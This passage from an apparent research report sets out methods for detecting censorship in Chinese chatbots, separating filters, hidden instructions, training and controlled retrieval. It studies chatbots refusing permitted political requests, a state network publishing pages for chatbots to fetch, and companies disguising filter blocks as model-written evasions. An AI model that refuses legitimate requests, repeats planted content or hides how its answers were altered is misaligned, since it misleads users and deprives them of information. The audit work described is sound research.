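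The next step is to put the chatbot's own search terms into an uncensored search engine. In the NDSS study, these terms were visible in the network traffic of four of the five services (all but Qwen). Using the original question instead could be misleading, because a chatbot that turns a question about the Tiananmen massacre into a search for "Tiananmen history" will fetch different pages even from an uncensored search engine. The rewording is worth recording separately because it may itself be a form of control.

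Suppose a tester asks 20 questions about a recent protest and 20 control questions about a recent football tournament, and the chatbot fetches ten pages for each. The counts below are invented.

| Subject | State-media pages, chatbot | State-media pages, uncensored search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 150 of 200 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 points |
| Football | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 15 points |

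The chatbot favours state media even on football, perhaps because it favours Chinese sites in general. Its tilt towards state media is 30 percentage points (45 − 15) larger on the sensitive subject.

Different kinds of control can produce the same totals. If the chatbot fetched seven or eight state-media pages for every protest question, that would suggest that its search engine ranks state media higher. If it fetched only state media for 15 of the questions and none for the other five, that would look more like soft censorship, in which certain words in the search terms trigger an approved list. The tester should therefore report the results for each question. The tester should also treat the 20 questions as the sample, rather than the 200 pages, because pages fetched for the same question tend to resemble each other.

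An approved list is easier to detect when a chatbot fetches many pages. If approved sites normally supply a share a of the results, the chance that all n pages come from them without any list is

a^n

If a is 0.7, the chance is 17 percent for five pages, about the number Qwen fetched per question in the NDSS study. For the 27 pages Kimi fetched, it is less than one in 10,000. The formula treats the pages as independent, so the true chances are higher, but we still learn more from a question to Kimi than from a question to Qwen.

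These comparisons measure what the chatbot read but not how much the reading changed its answer. If the model's weights are open, a tester can measure that effect by asking a downloaded copy the same question twice, once with the pages the chatbot fetched and once with the pages from the uncensored search. Only the pages differ, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from them.

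The tester should repeat the whole test after a news event that happened after the model was trained, and ask the control questions each time, because sources change quickly even without censorship. For time-sensitive questions, Zhen and colleagues estimate that the number of cited pages halves with every 39 days of page age. They also found that a service's app and website shared only about half their source sites, so the tester should use only the app or only the website throughout.

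Control questions need to be about the same kind of subject as the sensitive ones. Government sites received 4.5 percent of the citations in answers to Zhen and colleagues' largely commercial questions, but 14.7 percent in answers to the questions about law. A tester who compared questions about a dissident's trial with questions about hotels would find more government pages cited for the trial even if nobody had restricted the search.

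The uncensored search is an imperfect baseline too. From Toronto, Citizen Lab could not open about one in six of the sites in its study of approved lists, and some of these were deliberately blocking foreign visitors. A search engine abroad may therefore miss Chinese pages that a chatbot company in China can fetch.

### The sources of Chinese chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 11 leading chatbots on false claims that favour China. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. They attribute the gap to the different sources available in each language. For example, the chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin but cited no Sputnik site in English.

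Deletion and flooding on the Mandarin web could produce this gap even if no chatbot company restricted its search.

Lin and Blachez's second audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from refusals. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24 percent of the time and the Western ones 0.5 percent. Subtracting the refusals leaves failure rates of 29 and 23.5 percent, a much smaller gap, and the audit tested only ten claims. Mediaweek also reports that the Chinese models relied more on Chinese state media, but gives no figure.

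### Pages written for chatbots to find

A state can also influence retrieval from outside by publishing pages for chatbots to fetch. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose training data was filtered to remove the network, puts it at over 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. If so, the network is a form of flooding.

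In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for using obscure prompts, not publishing them all, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. They ran 13 prompts repeatedly on four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site, usually while disputing or questioning the claim.

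All 34 answers that referred to Pravda came from prompts about narrow claims, while prompts about three widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to deliberate manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible. Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit such voids, and anyone publishing millions of pages for chatbots would expect to succeed mainly where nobody else had written anything. The study is therefore good evidence that the effect was small, but weak evidence of what the network's operators intended. It also cannot separate retrieval from training because, according to its appendix, the chatbots determined when to search.

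Openly state-run Russian outlets turn up in chatbot answers more often than the Pravda network does. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Russian state sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The user's wording had a large effect. State sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

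Other counts are higher. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 percent of their answers on foreign policy. FDD found "state-aligned" media in 57 percent of answers about three international conflicts, but its definition includes the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, which appeared 52 percent of the time. China Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, appeared in answers to 20 percent of the questions about Taiwan and China.

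None of these percentages shows that chatbots are worse than an ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a comparison made with NewsGuard, in which AI answers mostly cited state media at about the same rate as search engines linked to it. This is the best evidence against a large effect specific to chatbots. Chatbots also failed less often than search engines, but NPR defined failure differently for each. A chatbot could fail by leaving a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information.

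### Do chatbots inherit the search engine's rules?

The seventh prediction was that chatbots would inherit the rules of the search engines they use. There is too little evidence to confirm or reject it. None of these audits of cited sources compared the pages a Chinese chatbot cites with those its own search engine shows ordinary users.

The few relevant observations tend to contradict the prediction, at least for users abroad. In the NDSS study, Qwen and Kimi often fetched Wikipedia pages for sensitive questions, and Kimi's international website has cited Human Rights Watch on religious freedom in China. A search limited to approved Chinese sites would probably have returned neither source. But it is unclear which search engines supplied those pages, and the same services may search differently for users in mainland China.

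Ablove and colleagues found that the chat service's own warning flags accompanied every block Baidu-Chat made before any search results arrived, which points to a filter in the chatbot. These blocks look closer to the prediction because an empty search could have caused them, but Baidu rarely returned nothing for the names that Citizen Lab tested. An inherited rule would therefore more often produce one-sided links than no links.

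Baidu-Chat would still be the best place to test the prediction, since Baidu runs both the chatbot and the search engine, and the chatbot generally searches for the question itself. A tester could first find names for which Baidu's search engine currently shows results only from approved sites, then ask Baidu-Chat about the same names, from inside mainland China if possible. If the chatbot regularly fetched pages from other sites, the prediction would have failed in the case where it should be easiest to confirm.

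## Telling the methods apart by their traces

When a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject or repeats the government's view of it, several methods of control could have produced the same response. A tester can usually narrow them down by changing one condition at a time and asking a control question alongside every sensitive one.

### The order of the tests

It makes sense to look for filters first, because if a service blocks a question before the model reads it, the tester learns nothing about how the company trained the model.

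1. Ask the sensitive question and the control question alternately, through one route, and note the model's version and the date. If both fail about equally often, the likely cause is an outage, general caution or a weak model.
2. Save what the server sends. A content-filter code, or answer text that arrives and then vanishes, indicates a filter. A refusal that arrives in small pieces with a normal ending probably comes from the model.
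3. Put both questions to a downloaded copy with no added instructions, in at least two languages. Refusals and official answers that remain come from training. Those that disappear come from something around the model, unless the hosted service runs a different version.
4. On the hosted service, switch the web search on and off at random. If official answers become more common with search on, give the fetched pages to the downloaded copy. If its answers change in the same way, the pages are enough to explain the difference.
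5. If the two still differ with search off and no sign of a filter, suspect hidden instructions. Add the suspected instruction to the downloaded copy and see whether its answers now match.
6. Compare the downloaded model with its base version, the model as it stood before training on preferred answers. Later training probably added whatever the base version lacks. A slant already present in the base version points to the original data.

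The last comparison is difficult because a base version continues text and often does not answer questions properly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing internal values (activations). It trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the finished model's internal values on harmless text. Afterward, the two versions' internal values also matched on other subjects, but they remained very different on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure left no such gap between two versions of Llama 2.

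Alibaba's later training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects in particular. The gap does not show what the change did or who wanted it. Training a model to answer questions about Chinese politics more accurately might also leave a gap.

### What each method leaves behind

In this table, an innocent explanation is anything other than deliberate political control by the company.

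| Method | Trace | Access needed | Innocent explanation | Does the trace survive download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The same block on nearly every try, before any search or answer | Network traffic or error codes | An outage, or a filter aimed at something else, such as pornography | No |
| Output filter | Answer text arrives, then an error or a cut; varies between tries | Network traffic | A dropped connection or slow browser | No |
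| Hidden instruction | Hosted answers differ from the downloaded copy's with search off and no block | Hosted service and weights | A newer version or different settings | No |
| Later training | Refusals or official answers in the finished model that the base version lacks | Weights of both versions | General caution, or habits learned from another model's output | Yes |
| Selected training data | Facts missing or slanted in the base version | Base weights, and ideally the training data | The available text was already censored, or there was little of it | Yes |
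| Retrieval | Fetched pages lean towards official sources more than on control questions, and answers change with them | List of fetched pages and a search switch | Official pages are free to read, or the company favours its own sites | No |

The row on selected training data has the weakest evidence, because the effects of a developer's own exclusions can look just like the censorship bias that Ahmed and colleagues tested for.

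How often a refusal repeats is a useful but limited clue to its source, and the downloaded copy gives much better evidence. Most input filters in the NDSS study blocked a question in all five runs. Ablove and colleagues also saw some refusals that seemed to come from the models themselves, and these appeared in only about three runs out of five. If a trained refusal has a 60 percent chance of appearing each time, the probability of five in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. A filter that always fires is therefore about 13 times as likely to produce five refusals out of five. But the 60 percent is an average over a small number of questions, and a company could well have trained its model to refuse questions about 1989 every time.

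Several methods often act at once. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts critical of China, Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often than with harmless requests. Moonshot's filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests, can explain at most 27.5 of those points. At least 36 points must have another cause, most likely the model's own training.

A model's reasoning can also contain a trace. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 may stop reasoning step by step when one part of a mixed request is politically sensitive. A tester could embed a sensitive question in an ordinary task and see where the reasoning stops. The tester would need to repeat this on a downloaded copy, because a filter on the hosted service might also cut the reasoning short.

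### How many times to ask

A block that fires 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7^5). To see a block that fires with probability q at least once with probability c, a tester needs this many tries, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − q)

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the block that fires 30 percent of the time, a tester needs nine tries. A block that fires half the time takes five tries, and one that fires 10 percent of the time takes 29. A tester who sees no block in five tries can't conclude much, because about one in 20 such tests would miss a block that fires 45 percent of the time.

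Repeating a question does not make up for having too few questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* first compared models on eight sensitive questions about China and eight similar ones about Western countries. Kimi K2 refused the questions about China 88 percentage points more often. With 32 questions of each kind, the gap was 9 points. Baidu's Ernie refused the Western questions 50 points more often in the smaller test, but refused the questions about China 74 points more often in the larger one. With eight questions of each kind, one changed answer moves the gap by 12.5 points.

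### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a tester asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. As a control, the tester also asks about Kent State University in Ohio, where soldiers shot and killed four students during a protest in 1970. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* also pairs these two events. The tester asks each question 20 times in each setting. All the counts below are invented.

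| Setting | Blocked | Refused | Official answer | Factual answer | Factual answer to control question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copy, Chinese | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Downloaded copy, English | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Hosted, Chinese, search off | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Hosted, English, search off | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Hosted, Chinese, search on | 4 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| Hosted, English, search on | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 19 |

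The chatbot answered the control question factually 118 times out of 120, so a general reluctance to discuss the killing of protesters can't explain the other results. The downloaded copy refused six times in Chinese with no filter present, so those refusals come from training. Its 16 factual answers in English show it has learned what happened. The eight official answers in Chinese also come from training, but the tester would need the base version to tell whether they came from the text the model first learned from or from later training.

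The blocks appear only on the hosted service. Suppose the traffic shows part of an answer before each block, which points to an output filter. With search off, factual answers in Chinese fall from six in the downloaded copy to one on the hosted service, while refusals and official answers together fall only from 14 to 12. The filter seems to remove mostly factual answers, and the tester can check this by reading the removed text. Nothing suggests a hidden instruction, since refusals and official answers are about as common on the hosted service as in the downloaded copy. If the hosted service had given 15 official answers with search off, an instruction or a newer version would be the likely reason.

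With search turned on, the number of official answers in Chinese rises from seven to 13. If search made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11 percent of the time, so the increase is only weak evidence that retrieval is controlled. With 60 tries in each setting and the same proportions, that chance would fall to about 0.2 percent. The tester can therefore report control through training and an output filter with some confidence, but should collect more answers before concluding that retrieval is controlled too.

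### False alarms

Models everywhere refuse some political requests out of general caution. *R1dacted* (2025) controls for this by asking reference models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama the same question. It calls a refusal "global" if the others refuse too and "local" if they answer. Changing the tone of a question also helps. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative ones.

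Another check is whether the model also fails to comply with harmless requests. In Quelle and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests critical of China but just 70 percent of the harmless ones, so the 17 percent of critical requests it did not comply with are not by themselves evidence of censorship.

A tester can rule out ignorance by asking in another language. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. Editing a model's internal values to remove its refusals is a less reliable check. When *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* did this to Qwen3-8B, the model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. The model may not have known the facts, or the edit may have damaged its access to facts it had learned. Three other models gave mostly accurate or partly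 accurate answers after the same edit.

An outage should affect sensitive and control questions equally. Outages come in clusters, so it is better to spread the tries over several days than to send them all in an hour. Dropping every error from the data is a mistake, because some may be blocks. Even a genuine filter code may be unrelated to politics. For example, Spörer found no apparent reason for Zhipu's filter to reject a question about the annual report of PTT, a Thai company.

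Translation can create differences that look political. An English question about the "Tiananmen massacre" and a Chinese one about the "Tiananmen incident" differ in tone as well as language. The Chinese phrase can also refer to a 1976 protest in the square, so a correct answer about that protest might look like evasion. Native speakers should check that the versions match, and the tester should try more than one wording in each language.

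Finally, the judge may mislabel answers. Google's Gemini rated 96 answers for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* and labelled 43 as evasive in the Chinese government's favour, but a human rater agreed on only 14.

### American models that refuse too

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that a refusal is weak evidence of a state order. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models in March 2026, eight of them American. It asked each for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish people under laws against criticising the authorities, while Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

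The board sent every request in English from an Australian address, repeated it five times, and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters. In the whole study, which also included other kinds of question, 476 of 14,000 requests failed for technical reasons. The board checked the error types and found no sign of content blocking, so it excluded the failed requests instead of counting them as refusals.

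On average, the models refused 34 percent of the flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer places. Results for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
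| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Three American models, from Anthropic, Meta and Google, had a larger gap than either DeepSeek model, so the gap by itself is not evidence of orders from Beijing. Refusals about China alone can't explain DeepSeek's figures either. China was one of five restrictive countries, so a model that refused every request about China and none about the other four would have a refusal rate of only about 20 percent.

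Concern for the user's safety could explain some of the refusals. Handing out flyers against the Thai king in Bangkok can lead to prison, and the models refused flyers more often than limericks. The board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When the answer was no, 57 percent of the explanations mentioned risk for protests in restrictive countries, compared with 12 percent for protests elsewhere. But neither safety nor local law explains why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5 percent of those about the other freer places.

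The models' own explanations do not establish why they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to criticise Xi Jinping "or any other political leader" in a flyer, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. The board could not determine the cause. The companies might have been able to explain it, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Without evidence of a government request, the refusals do not count as censorship under Batke and Edelson's definition.

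The models' opinions separated them much better than their refusals did. The board asked whether leaders had done a good job, deserved support or gave people reason to protest. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its opinions about China, but in only 46 or 47 percent of those about Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Japan. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the largest gap in refusals, favoured the Chinese authorities in 3 percent of its opinions.

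The board's results also suggest an improvement to the best control questions so far. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, setting each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused far more often when the setting was China, and treated the other two about equally. This rules out a general tendency to refuse political requests, but not caution about all repressive countries, which the American models also seemed to show. Adding Saudi Arabia or Thailand as a fourth setting would test for that caution.

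Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models refused to help mobilise people more often than they refused to express opinions, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Concern for users is harder to accept as an explanation for this than for the study's other main result. The finding supports the prediction about mobilisation more directly than earlier tests did, although the models also refused some plain criticism. Because the study counted filter errors as refusals, filters may account for part of the pattern.

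### Reasons to leave fainter traces

Ablove and colleagues call training an ideal method for the Chinese government, because a trained answer reaches the user in the same way as any other. Companies also have reason to give official answers rather than refuse, because users notice official answers less and the Chinese standard limits needless refusals.

Alibaba's models may already be moving this way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tested four Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5 refused one, Qwen3 refused four, and two versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. Over the same period, the average score for following the official line rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. The sample is small and covers only one company's models, which also differed in size. The scores also came from the same AI judge that overcounted evasion elsewhere.

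Training is still too unreliable to replace filters. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. One answer called the change a normal rotation of officials, while the other four described a dismissal and the reported reasons for it.

A cheaper option is to keep the filters and hide them. The company could check the whole answer before sending any of it, then replace a blocked answer with a polite evasion that arrives in small pieces, as if the model had written it. Users would then no longer see error codes. The codes could disappear from the websites first, because developers who pay to use the programming interfaces need to know why a request failed.

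Open weights would still expose such a filter, because the downloaded copy would give the answer that the website withheld. A company could prevent this comparison by no longer publishing its best models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that for closed models, outsiders can't separate the effects of training from those of filters.

Testers could recover much of what they lose if they had access to the right records and settings. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services let customers switch off some filters, as the Oversight Board did. If a Chinese company gave approved testers the same option, they could measure its filters directly. To measure the effects of later training, testers need the base version of each model and a way to confirm that the hosted service runs the version they downloaded. For retrieval, they need a record of the pages the service fetched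 and discarded, and for training data, they need a list of the sources the developer considered and rejected.

None of this would reveal an order from the state. The board therefore wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a law or a request has affected an answer. American companies may be able to do that, but Chinese propaganda directives are secret, and a company that published one could lose its permission to operate. It is more realistic to ask Chinese chatbot companies for technical access. A company worried that publishing its keyword list would help people evade it could show the list to testers in confidence.
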